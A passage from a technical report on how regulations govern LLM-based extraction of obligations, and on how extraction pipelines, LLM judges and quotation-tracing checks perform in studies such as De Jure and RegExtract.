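These problems are less severe for extraction than for open-ended advice. A company can test the model on its own unpublished records, written after the model's training ended. If the pipeline quotes the passage behind each value, a reviewer can check the value without knowing how the model arrived at it. Running a fixed copy of the model in-house prevents unannounced changes. Unreliable confidence scores are harder to fix, because the company has to compare them with reference labels for its own documents.

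The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can miss a systematic error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's tool that read reports of manufacturing deviations and proposed a risk rating for each. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. Nobody noticed that the packaging site never received a "high" until Bhandari's team compared several months of ratings by site. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile",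 which the packaging site's reports didn't contain, so it missed some deviations that should have been rated high. This is one consultant's account of one client.

EMA responded to the objections with a two-day workshop. Outside experts presented evidence on 30 June 2026, and the group drafting the annex reviewed it in private on 1 July. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the questions included whether guardrails, such as automatic checks on a model's output, can reliably catch invented data, and what evidence would show that they can. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

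The test for what the annex permits could change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters had to decide whether to keep asking if a model is deterministic or instead consider its effect on product quality and patient safety and how a company could reduce the risks.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final annex to the European Commission. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft, so the exclusion of language models remained a proposal. Once the annex is final, inspectors will use it to judge compliance with EU manufacturing rules, including at factories elsewhere that export to the EU.

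### What lawyers must verify

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure binds anyone who files a document in a US federal trial court. A lawyer who presents a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support or, where the document specifically says so, are likely to have it after further investigation. The certification rests on the lawyer's knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

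The standard therefore applies to the inquiry, and an average error rate can't substitute for that inquiry. Suppose a pipeline searches 400 supply contracts and lists 60 late deliveries in a table for a complaint. At 98% precision, about one of the 60 would be false. Checking all 60 against their source passages would take a few hours, so a court could easily find it unreasonable to file the table unchecked.

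Rule 11 has much less bearing on recall, because the lawyer certifies the 60 deliveries in the complaint but doesn't certify that there were no others. Missing a strong claim may breach the lawyer's duty of competence to the client, but that duty comes from rules of professional conduct. Rule 11 also excludes discovery, the exchange of documents between the parties before trial, which has its own certification under Rule 26(g). Nor does Rule 11 apply to contract reviews or compliance calendars that never reach a court.

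The main national guidance for that work is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and interprets the ABA's model rules, which bind lawyers only in the form each state adopts. It covers competence, confidentiality, supervision, fees and other duties. Under the opinion, how much lawyers should check for accuracy depends on the tool and the task.

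The opinion gives an example close to structured extraction, in which a lawyer uses a generative AI tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller set of the contracts and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, reading all the rest may be unnecessary. The ABA thus accepts testing on a sample, but it gives no sample size or required level of accuracy, which leaves a lot of room for weak tests. For example, a tool that gets one contract in ten wrong has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 20.

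Under *Whiting*, a lawyer must read and verify every citation in a brief, so checking a sample is not enough. The ruling didn't rest on Rule 11, which covers only trial courts. It is compatible with the ABA's contract-review example because a brief has a few dozen citations, any of which a judge may rely on, whereas a contract review can involve thousands of documents, too many to read twice.

### Certified environmental reports

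US environmental rules make the person who signs a document responsible for certifying its accuracy. Under 40 CFR 122.22, which covers permits to discharge into rivers and other waters, a senior company officer must sign the permit application. The officer or a representative authorised in writing, such as a plant manager, must sign the reports. The signatory certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

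The signatory also certifies that staff prepared the document under a system designed to ensure that qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information. The certification is based on the signatory's questions to the people who manage that system or gather the information. If a language model copies laboratory results into the report, it is part of that system. A plant manager who doesn't know the model is in use, or has never asked how it was tested, would have trouble making the statement honestly. Since a model is not "qualified personnel", the wording arguably requires a competent person to evaluate what it extracts.

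Major sources of air pollution face a similar rule. Under 40 CFR 70.5(d), a responsible official must certify the truth, accuracy and completeness of every application, report and compliance certification, after reasonable inquiry. Section 70.6(c)(5) requires a compliance certification at least once a year, which must identify each permit condition it covers and state whether the company complied.

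In practice, completeness requires high recall. A yearly certification built from a pipeline's list omits every condition the pipeline missed, however accurate the other entries are. The official may not have lied, because the official certifies only a belief formed after reasonable inquiry. But the certification is incomplete, and neither rule allows a percentage of omissions. A company can greatly reduce the risk by having someone read the full permit once and check the list against it, since the conditions change only when the regulator amends or renews the permit.

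Separate rules in 40 CFR Part 3 cover electronic filing. An electronic signature binds the signatory as a handwritten one would. State systems that receive reports must be able to prove that no one altered a report without detection and that the signatory had the chance to review it in readable form before signing. These safeguards establish who signed which figures, but not whether the figures match the laboratory's results, because any extraction error occurred before the report reached the system.

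### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's main accuracy and record-keeping requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk either because its intended use is listed in Annex III or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do.

Most legal and environmental extraction falls under neither route. The table gives the likely classification of six invented cases under the Act as adopted in 2024.

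| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A factory lists the duties in its own permit | Not high-risk |
| A law firm extracts renewal dates from leases | Not high-risk |
| A court office sorts incoming documents by type | Not high-risk |
| A tool helps a judge to establish the facts and apply the law to them | High-risk |
| An insurer extracts diagnoses and uses them to assess a person's risk and price their health insurance | High-risk |
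| Hospital software recommends treatment from extracted records, and is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk |

A system used in an Annex III area can still fall outside the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. Examples in the Act's preamble include a system that turns unstructured data into structured data, which is close to a definition of extraction.

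The exemption doesn't cover a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as health or reliability. It is also doubtful for a tool whose output largely determines the decision. A pipeline that copies the dates from a benefits application into a form probably qualifies. One that extracts "fit for work" from a doctor's ambiguous letter may not, because a caseworker could reject the claim because of that field. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

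Three articles matter most for high-risk extraction:

- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
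- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

Article 15 requires the provider to publish an accuracy figure but lets the provider choose which one. A hospital or court that buys the system could compare the stated recall with its own acceptance criterion, but the comparison is useful only if the provider tested the system on similar documents and counted errors in the same way.

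None of these three articles applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2027 to those that are high-risk under product law. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The package entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July 2026, according to another law firm, Cooley, six days before the articles would have started to apply to Annex III systems.

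Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those listed in Annex III, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. Other parts of the Act already apply, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

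### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Legal force, December 2026 | Accuracy demand | Record demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's guidance on AI | Draft, and non-binding even when final | Acceptance criteria that match the model risk, with confidence intervals | A plan, and a report of results and deviations |
| 21 CFR 11.10 | Binding, with some enforcement discretion | Validation for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance | Time-stamped audit trail, kept as long as the record |
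| PIC/S's Annex 22 | Draft | At least as good as the process replaced; no language models in critical uses | Test plan, test data, results and records of human review |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | Binding in federal trial courts | Reasonable inquiry into law and facts | Signature on the filing |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Professional guidance | Checking suited to the tool and the task | No specific audit record |
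| 40 CFR 122.22 (water) | Binding | True, accurate and complete, to the signatory's best knowledge and belief | Signed certification; monitoring records generally kept for three years under a related rule |
| 40 CFR 70.5(d) (air) | Binding | True, accurate and complete, after reasonable inquiry | Signed certification; monitoring records kept for five years under a related rule |
| 40 CFR Part 3 (electronic filing) | Binding | None for the extracted values | Proof of who signed and that no one altered the report undetected |
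| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Binding law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 | "Appropriate" accuracy, stated in the instructions | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |

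## How a pipeline turns a regulation into structured obligations

An extraction pipeline works through a regulation in steps, and each step can lose or change a duty. *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that includes most of the usual steps and runs without expert labels or human review. The team, from the US investment company Vanguard, tested De Jure on the Investment Advisers Act (a US securities law that the SEC enforces), the HIPAA Privacy Rule (US rules on health information) and the EU AI Act.

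The table follows Condition 4.2, the invented reporting duty for outfall W1, through a typical pipeline.

| Step | Input | Output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the file | The permit as a PDF | Text with headings, lists and tables marked | A table loses its column headings |
| Split by section | The whole text | Condition 4.2 as a separate passage | The exception ends up in another passage |
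| Select passages | All the passages | Those likely to matter | The filter drops a definition or a schedule |
| Fill the schema | Condition 4.2 | A record with fixed fields | "May" becomes "shall", or a field stays empty |
| Resolve references | The record and the rest of the permit | A record with definitions and cross-references filled in | The deadline comes from the wrong clause |
| Check | The record and its source | Scores or error messages | A wrong record passes |
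| Repair | The record and the errors found | A corrected record | The rewrite adds a new error |

### Parsing and splitting

De Jure first converts each document to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables. It then cuts the text at markers such as "§", "Article" or "Rule". Each piece keeps its section number and a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone edits the source.

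Tables that continue onto a second page can cause errors at this stage. Suppose the permit listed its reporting deadlines in a table instead of in Condition 4.2:

| Outfall | Report due (days after quarter ends) | Maximum temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 28 | 25 |
| W2 | 14 | 28 |

If the page ends after W1, the parser may treat the W2 row as a separate table with no headings. A model could then take 28 as the deadline for W2, when the report is due after 14 days. The record would quote a real row of the permit, so the mistake would be easy to overlook. The pipeline needs to rejoin the table before extraction.

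Splitting can also separate a duty from its exception. If the permit put the exception in Condition 4.3, a pipeline that processed each condition separately would record Condition 4.2 without it. De Jure has this weakness because it sends each section to the model on its own. Its later quality check uses the text of the same section, so it can't detect the omission.

### Selecting passages

Some pipelines discard text before extraction to save time and avoid false positives. Spangher and colleagues' prompt for US federal rules limits extraction to the part of each document that will become law, which excludes the agency's long introduction. Gulati (2025), in *Extracting obligations from regulatory text*, describes a broader filter that skips introductions, definitions, annexes and tables. This filter cut processing time by 40%, but it would discard the table of deadlines in the permit above.

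*RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) compared extracting values from full documents with extracting them from selected passages. Two experts labelled 20 US state documents on PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the average score for extracted values was 0.74 on the full text, 0.71 on passages chosen by a language model and 0.70 on passages chosen by a search tool. The selected passages were most likely to omit document dates, reference numbers and legal status, which often appear far from the text about PFAS.

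Current models can take in most permits whole, but some miss more rules when asked for all of them at once. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) converted 22 excerpts from a telecommunications code into formal rules. When they gave GPT-4o all the excerpts together, the share of expert-written rules with a counterpart in its output fell from 81% to 58%, partly because the model merged separate rules. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse, though o4-mini did slightly better. A sensible compromise is to supply the whole permit as context and ask for the duties in one section at a time.

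### What retrieval adds and risks

Retrieval, a search step that fetches passages for the model, is more useful when the source is too large to give the model in full. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* at Chalmers University of Technology, Mariyanayagam (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93 information security risks. An expert had matched each risk to a clause in the ISO 27002 security standard and another in 2025 guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The models either named the clauses from memory or chose from five that a search had fetched.

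| Model and source | Correct from memory | Correct with retrieval | Right clause among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ISO | 43.0% | 79.6% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ISO | 86.0% | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.1, ENISA | 0% | 33.3% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ENISA | 0% | 35.5% | 63.4% |

Retrieval greatly improved GPT-5.1's results on the ISO standard, where Claude already did well without it. Neither model could identify the right ENISA clause without retrieval, probably because the guidance was too recent to be in their training data. A company's own permit is also unlikely to be in the training data, so it poses the same problem.

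The model can't choose a clause that the search missed, and the search missed the right clause for 34 of the 93 risks on the ENISA guidance. When the right clause was among the five clauses the search returned, GPT-5.1 chose it 53% of the time and Claude 56%. Each setup ran only once, so Claude's drop on the ISO standard, a difference of one risk, means little.

The thesis tested matching, which suits retrieval better than listing every obligation in a document does. If a permit has 50 obligations, a search for the five most relevant passages will miss most of them. To list them all, the pipeline should process every section and use retrieval only to fetch related text, such as definitions.

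### Filling the schema

For each section, De Jure asks a model for the section's citation, title and dates, any definitions, and a list of rules. Each rule has a type, such as obligation or permission, and a separate field for who must comply. The rule itself has nine fields, which Condition 4.2 would fill like this:

| Field | Value for Condition 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Action | Send a report of discharges from outfall W1 |
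| Action object | The regulator |
| Method | None stated |
| Conditions | The treatment plant is in operation |
| Constraints | Within 28 days of the end of each calendar quarter |
| Exceptions | No discharge from W1 in that quarter |
| Penalties | None stated |
| Purpose | None stated |
| Verbatim text | Condition 4.2, word for word |

The schema has no separate field for deadlines, so a compliance calendar would need another step to turn the constraint into dates. It also accepts an empty list of exceptions, because many rules have none, so a record that dropped the "unless" clause would still be valid.

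A rule's conditions are harder to extract than the duty itself. In the tests by Horner and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 produced a rule with the right duty or permission for 44 of the 52 expert-written rules, but the conditions were also right for only 36 of the 52 (69%). No model did better. The scoring matched rules one to one, so it penalised a model that correctly split one rule into several. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) argues that newer models and multi-step workflows have made this kind of extraction much more reliable, so these 2025 results probably understate what current models can do.

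All the labels for obligation, permission and prohibition were correct in those tests, but models can still confuse "may" with "shall". For example, a model could turn "the permit holder may send the report by email" into a duty to use email. One of Guliani and colleagues' examples of a successful repair has a similar problem. Under the HIPAA text, organisations "may use any security measures" that reasonably meet the standards, but in De Jure's summary they "must implement security measures". The final version passed the quality check with full marks for accuracy. The summary is partly defensible because other parts of the section do impose duties, but the passage quoted in the record gives organisations a choice.

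"Should" is also ambiguous. The compliance officers who advised Gulati treated it as mandatory in regulatory texts, whereas *ComplianceNLP* has a separate class for recommendations. The team has to decide what the word means in each type of document and include that definition in the prompt.

Dividing the work can improve recall. Gulati first asked for complete records in one pass, which missed obligations. Listing the obligations first and then analysing each one found many more, though he gives no figures. Circi and colleagues instead used separate prompts for the regulations and for details about the document, such as its title. GPT-4o's recall rose from 83% to 96%, but these figures exclude documents with unusable output, such as malformed data, and the number of those rose from one to four out of 20. If they are counted as zero, recall is 79% for the single prompt and 77% for the separate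 prompts, so the gain disappears.

### Definitions and cross-references

Suppose Condition 4.2 required the report "within the reporting period", and Schedule 1 defined that period as 28 days from the end of the quarter. A model given only Condition 4.2 might leave the deadline blank or supply a plausible but wrong figure, such as 30 days.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found this problem in commercial contracts. When a search tool chose the passages, they included the definition needed to answer a question only 29% to 44% of the time. Wu and Xiao then gave GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 contract questions, with extra weight on difficult ones. Adding the definitions corrected 163 answers but made 83 right answers wrong, reducing the error rate from 21.3% to 16.0%. The exact rates are uncertain because language models wrote the questions and the answer key, which contains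 some errors.

Asking the model again is a poor way to find these mistakes. On a separate set of questions with invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 229 incorrectly, and it repeated the same wrong answer to 93 of those in all ten further attempts. Supplying the source's definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote a definition from its general knowledge, accuracy was only 71%. The pipeline should therefore look up each defined term in the document and copy the definition into the prompt.

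Ordinary software can follow most cross-references. *Bundesrecht* (2026) describes a tool that finds the text that citations to German statutes refer to. A manual check of 433 references found 24 errors, or 5.5%. Fifteen occurred because the tool miscounted sentences around a list. In another seven, a shortened citation omitted a level of numbering, and the tool returned a broader provision than the one cited. De Jure records cross-references but does not fetch the text they refer to.

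De Jure corrects definitions before rules, because one wrong definition can affect every rule that uses the term. If a permit defined "quarter" as starting on 1 February and the pipeline recorded 1 January, every quarterly deadline would be wrong. The reasoning is sound, but Guliani and colleagues didn't test whether the order matters. Their published prompt for repairing a rule also has no place for the corrected definitions, although their algorithm outline passes the whole record to each repair.

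### Checks and repair

Ordinary code can catch some errors with little computation. It can confirm that dates are valid and that the quoted passage appears in the source. It can also flag a record if the quotation contains "unless" but the exceptions field is empty, or if the quotation contains "may" but the summary contains "must". The last check would have flagged the HIPAA record.

De Jure relies mainly on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge is Compass, from the AI company Cohere, and it is separate from the models that extract the rules. It applies 19 criteria in three stages:

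| Stage | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Section details (6) | Completeness, fidelity to the source, no invented content, title quality, precise citations and dates, sensible use of optional fields |
| Definitions (5) | Completeness, fidelity to the source, no invented content, precision and formatting, quality of terms |
| Rules (8) | Completeness, concise summary, correct rule type, correct parties, fidelity to the source, neutrality, clear action, no invented content |

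The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 and gives a reason. If the average for a stage is below 90% (4.5 out of 5), the extraction model tries again, using the section, the faulty record and the judge's comments. De Jure allows at most three repair attempts per stage and keeps the highest-scoring version, even if it is below 90%.

A rule can pass on its average score despite a serious error. A rule that scored 1 for completeness and 5 on the other seven criteria would average exactly 4.5 and pass. The judge is also instructed to treat a missing condition or constraint as a minor issue. The 28-day deadline in Condition 4.2 is a constraint, so a record without it could pass easily.

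The repairs raise the scores. In a test on HIPAA with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, allowing one attempt instead of none had almost no effect, but raising the limit to two improved the average for definitions by 1.25 points. The algorithm published by Guliani and colleagues scores each draft before rewriting it and never scores the last rewrite, so with a limit of one it always keeps the original. If the actual code does the same, a single repair accounts for most of the improvement. This would be a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the model needs several tries to improve a bad first draft.

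### What De Jure's results show

The two models that Vanguard tested on all three texts averaged above 4.70 out of 5. "Rules" in the table is the average for the eight rule criteria alone.

| Text | GPT-5-mini, overall | GPT-5-mini, rules | Qwen3-VL-8B, overall | Qwen3-VL-8B, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Advisers Act | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.64 |
| HIPAA | 4.76 | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| EU AI Act | 4.71 | 4.71 | 4.71 | 4.65 |

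In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 100 questions about HIPAA twice, once from the rules De Jure extracted and once from the rules of an earlier pipeline. An LLM judge preferred the De Jure answers 73.8% of the time when each answer drew on one retrieved rule, and 84.0% of the time when each drew on ten.

Guliani and colleagues argue that explicit criteria can replace expert labels, which are expensive and have to be made again for each new regulation. The same judge can score any text and explain what is wrong with a record. They cite research showing that scores on separate criteria matched human judgement better than a single overall score. They also argue that their judge doesn't simply give high scores, because the averages fell from the SEC law to HIPAA to the EU AI Act. They had expected that order of difficulty based on how regular each text's structure is.

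That last argument is weak for the rules themselves, because their scores barely changed from one text to another. Most of the drop in scores came from section details and definitions. The extraction prompt also includes examples from US securities regulation, which may have helped on the SEC law, although the paper describes the prompt as free of domain-specific examples.

More importantly, the scores don't measure recall, so an average of 4.85 doesn't mean that the pipeline found 97% of the duties. The judge scores only the rules that the pipeline extracts, so missed rules don't lower the average. If a section contains ten duties and the pipeline extracts eight perfectly, the average for rules is 5.0 even though recall is 80%. The judge also doesn't assess sections that the extraction model marked as containing no rules.

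The scores may also be slightly inflated because the same judge chooses the best draft and grades it. Suppose three drafts are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Keeping the highest score would add about 0.17 points on average without improving the record.

The question-answering test is better evidence that the rules are useful, because the questions came from the HIPAA text and not from De Jure's output. But it only compares two pipelines, which could both have missed the same duty, and it covers only sections that the earlier pipeline had processed. An LLM judge's preference can overstate a practical difference. In the Chalmers thesis, an LLM judge preferred GPT-5.1's recommendations with retrieval in 80.7% of pairs, while a human expert found no significant difference on the ISO standard. To measure how many duties De Jure misses,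 experts would have to label the duties in a sample of sections.

### Fine-tuned small models and prompted large ones

Small fine-tuned models are an alternative to prompting a large general model. One component of *ComplianceNLP* labels words in a sentence with one of 23 types, such as regulated firm, threshold or compliance period. It can only label words already in the sentence, so it can't invent a deadline. It is also small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

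Their main weakness is a lack of context. *ComplianceNLP* was trained on single sentences, and Koniaris and colleagues gave their models one sentence of EU legislation at a time. A model used this way can't take account of an exception in the next sentence or a definition in a schedule. A large model can process the whole permit. It also handles unusual wording better than older software that searched for fixed patterns. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) explains that such software often missed duties inside conditions and exceptions.

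Fine-tuning can help even with few examples. Horner and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 excerpts. The number of fully correct rules rose from 32 to 36 out of 52, as many as o3 produced without fine-tuning, and precision rose from 68% to 80%. Further rounds of training on the same examples made the results worse.

Small models can also do fairly well with only a prompt, but how close they come to the GPT models depends on the measure. De Jure's judge scored Qwen3-VL-8B almost as highly as GPT-5-mini. Against the expert labels of Circi and colleagues, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B found 83% of the regulations and GPT-4o found 85%. But Granite scored only 0.30 for quoting the right supporting text, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o, so its records would be much harder to check.

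Cost is now a weaker reason to choose a small model. Spangher and colleagues spent about $340 on model calls for all the stages behind their published results, including extracting provisions from US federal rules. Paying experts to label thousands of training sentences would cost far more, so fine-tuning makes most sense when a company has a large, steady supply of similar documents or can't send them to an outside provider.

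## Tracing each extracted item back to its source

The record for Condition 4.2 contains a deadline of 28 days and a quoted passage given as its source, or provenance. The record can fail in three ways, each requiring a different check.

| Question | A record that fails | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage exist? | It quotes "within 30 days", which appears nowhere in the permit | Text search |
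| Does the passage support the value? | It stops quoting just before "unless" and lists no exceptions | Entailment checker or human reader |
| Can the company reconstruct the result? | The deadline is right, but nobody stored the model version or the reviewer's edit | Audit record |

### Finding the quoted passage

Ordinary software can check existence if the model returns a quotation. Models miscount character positions, so the pipeline in *Attributable by Construction* (2026) asks only for the exact words and lets code locate them. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* describes an open-source library that also ties each extracted item to exact positions in the source. A careful search has six steps:

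1. Compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the source file and store it with the permit's version date.
2. Normalise the parsed text and the quotation in the same way: rejoin words split across lines, reduce repeated spaces to one and straighten curly quotation marks. Keep a map back to the original positions.
3. Search for the normalised quotation.
4. If it appears once, store its position and copy the passage from the permit itself, so that reviewers never read the model's version of the wording.
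5. If it appears several times, as standard clauses often do, use the section number to choose between them or flag the record.
6. If it doesn't appear, find the closest passage, flag the record and show a reviewer the differences. If nothing is close, reject the quotation and ask the model again.

Many pipelines accept a quotation that is only similar to the source, which is risky for legal text. The phrase "within 28 days of the end of each calendar quarter" has 50 characters. Changing 28 to 14 alters two of them, so the wrong quotation is still 96% similar and passes a 95% threshold. Approximate matching is useful for locating a passage, but numbers, dates, negations and words such as "may" and "unless" should match exactly.

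The instructions for citation checking in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) allow a quotation to omit text with an ellipsis, provided the remaining text matches the source word for word. A quotation of Condition 4.2 could satisfy that rule and still leave out the exception, so a pipeline that extracts obligations should require continuous passages.

Most current models copy text well. *Traceable by Design* (2026), which analyses responses to an EU consultation, matched 99.1% of its quotations by exact or approximate search. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and quote their evidence. When formatting differences and marked omissions were allowed, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was in the cited section, but only 69.0% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were.

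A search can fail to find a passage in the source even when the model didn't invent it. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted 7.74% of its evidence passages as invented at an 80% similarity threshold. Excluding passages about tables and figures cut the rate to 1.44%. Emission limits are often in tables, so a pipeline for permits should store each table value's page, row and column as well as its text.

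Errors in the checking software can also prevent it from confirming a quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, reports 536,231 quotations that its search couldn't confirm. For 37.1% of them, the software had searched a different database field from the one the evidence came from. Others failed because the database stored quotation marks with an added backslash.

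When a quotation can't be matched to its source, the right response depends on how much harm losing the item would do. *Attributable by Construction* drops any claim whose quotation can't be matched and treats the small loss of recall as acceptable. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers are original, keeps the item but withdraws any finding against a paper if that finding relies on an unverified quotation. Flagging an unmatched obligation is usually better than dropping it, because a bad scan could otherwise remove a real duty from the compliance calendar.

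### Checking that the passage supports the value

A quotation can be genuine and still not fully support the claim attached to it. In the guideline test, Claude Opus 5 supplied a verified quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The share of claims fully supported was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5-mini. In most of the failures, the quotation supported part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the sentence it quoted recommends the aspirin without giving a week.

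The missing evidence was often in text the model had already been given. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the same sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. An extraction pipeline can reduce the problem by requiring a separate passage for each field. For example, a record might quote Schedule 1 for the deadline and Condition 4.2 for the duty.

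In 40 of Claude Opus 5's 401 incompletely supported claims, the model changed the force of a recommendation, for instance from "should" to "must". In a permit, the same error would turn advice into an obligation.

Teams can automate the support check with an entailment model, usually a small model trained to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The pipeline turns each extracted field into a sentence, such as "The report is due within 28 days of the quarter's end", and the model checks whether the quoted passage supports it.

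These checkers can fail badly when the evidence is insufficient. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), one checker detected only 5% of the 1,025 clinical claims that lacked enough evidence, and labelled nearly all the rest as supported or contradicted. Much of the error came from how the researchers combined its scores. For 61.5% of the misclassified claims, the checker assigned over 90% of its weighted probability to "neither", but the scoring rule compared only support with contradiction. A pipeline should treat "neither" as a failed check.

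On the full set of 1,587 clinical claims, including those with enough evidence, large language models were 79% to 84% accurate, against 27% for the entailment checker. But *InteGround* (2025) found that large language models tend to fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge and then accept the claim. Entailment checkers accepted claims less readily and missed more that the evidence did support.

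A wrong citation can be hard to detect when the passage it points to is on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) changed only the page number in real legal citations, so that each pointed to a different page of the same case. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning missed 40% of the altered citations in court opinions and 18% of those in legal briefs. It also rejected 13% to 14% of the valid citations. The miss rates may be slightly too high, because some altered pages could still support the point by chance.

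If a team ran that check on 1,000 citations, 20 of them wrong, the rates for court opinions imply that it would catch about 12 of the 20 and raise about 128 false alarms. About one alert in twelve would point to a wrong citation. A stricter prompt raised the share of wrong citations caught from 60% to 73%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 13% to 20%.

A model's reason for accepting a citation can be wrong too. In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed an altered page number, its explanation included a false claim that the page expressly contained certain words. Among the misses where the original sentence included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A plain text search would have caught those, which is a good reason to run one before asking any model whether the page supports the sentence.

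Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose another test, which gives the model only the cited passage and asks the original question again. If the answer changes, the passage wasn't enough. When GPT-4o chose its own supporting sentences, they reproduced its answer only 74% of the time on average across five datasets, and 71% of the time on contracts. Their system, BLIP, removes sentences until removing any more would change the answer.

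The method guarantees that the remaining text reproduces the model's answer, but that answer may be wrong. The shortest passage may also leave out context an auditor needs. For example, if the question is when the report is due, BLIP could discard a neighbouring sentence that contains an exception.

All these checks are still measured against human judgment, but people also disagree. Two of the researchers on the clinical guideline study judged 70 cases without seeing the model judge's verdicts. Their kappa with each other was 0.85, and the model's kappa with them was 0.86 and 0.81, so on that task the model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. Verma's three legal analysts all agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs.

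Agreement between two models is weaker evidence. In *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, two model judges agreed with a kappa of 0.68, above the team's preset minimum, but a blinded human check of 65 claims fell below its own preset minimum.

### RegExtract's separate scores for values and passages

RegExtract, the set of PFAS documents that Duke University and IBM released in October 2026, scores each extracted value and its source passage separately. Circi and colleagues included 46 regulations from 20 documents in 16 US states. Each document has six fields: title, location, date, reference number, status and definition of PFAS. Each regulation has eight, including who must comply, the products covered and any exceptions. This gives 488 labelled fields (20 × 6 + 46 × 8), each with a value and a source passage.

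The scoring pairs each regulation on the experts' list with the most similar one the model extracted. Precision, recall and F1 measure how many regulations the model found. Within each pair, dates, categories and yes-or-no fields must match exactly, while lists of products or exceptions are scored by F1 on their items.

ROUGE-L scores passages based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the experts marked 40 words and the model quoted 20 of them, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and the score is 0.67. An average of 0.64 could mean that most quotations partly overlap with the experts' passages, or that about a third are completely wrong.

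The table gives the regulation scores for all six models on the full documents, with examples included in the prompt. The last column is recalculated from the published figures.

| Model | Usable outputs (of 20) | F1 for finding regulations | Value score | Passage score | Value score if unusable outputs count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
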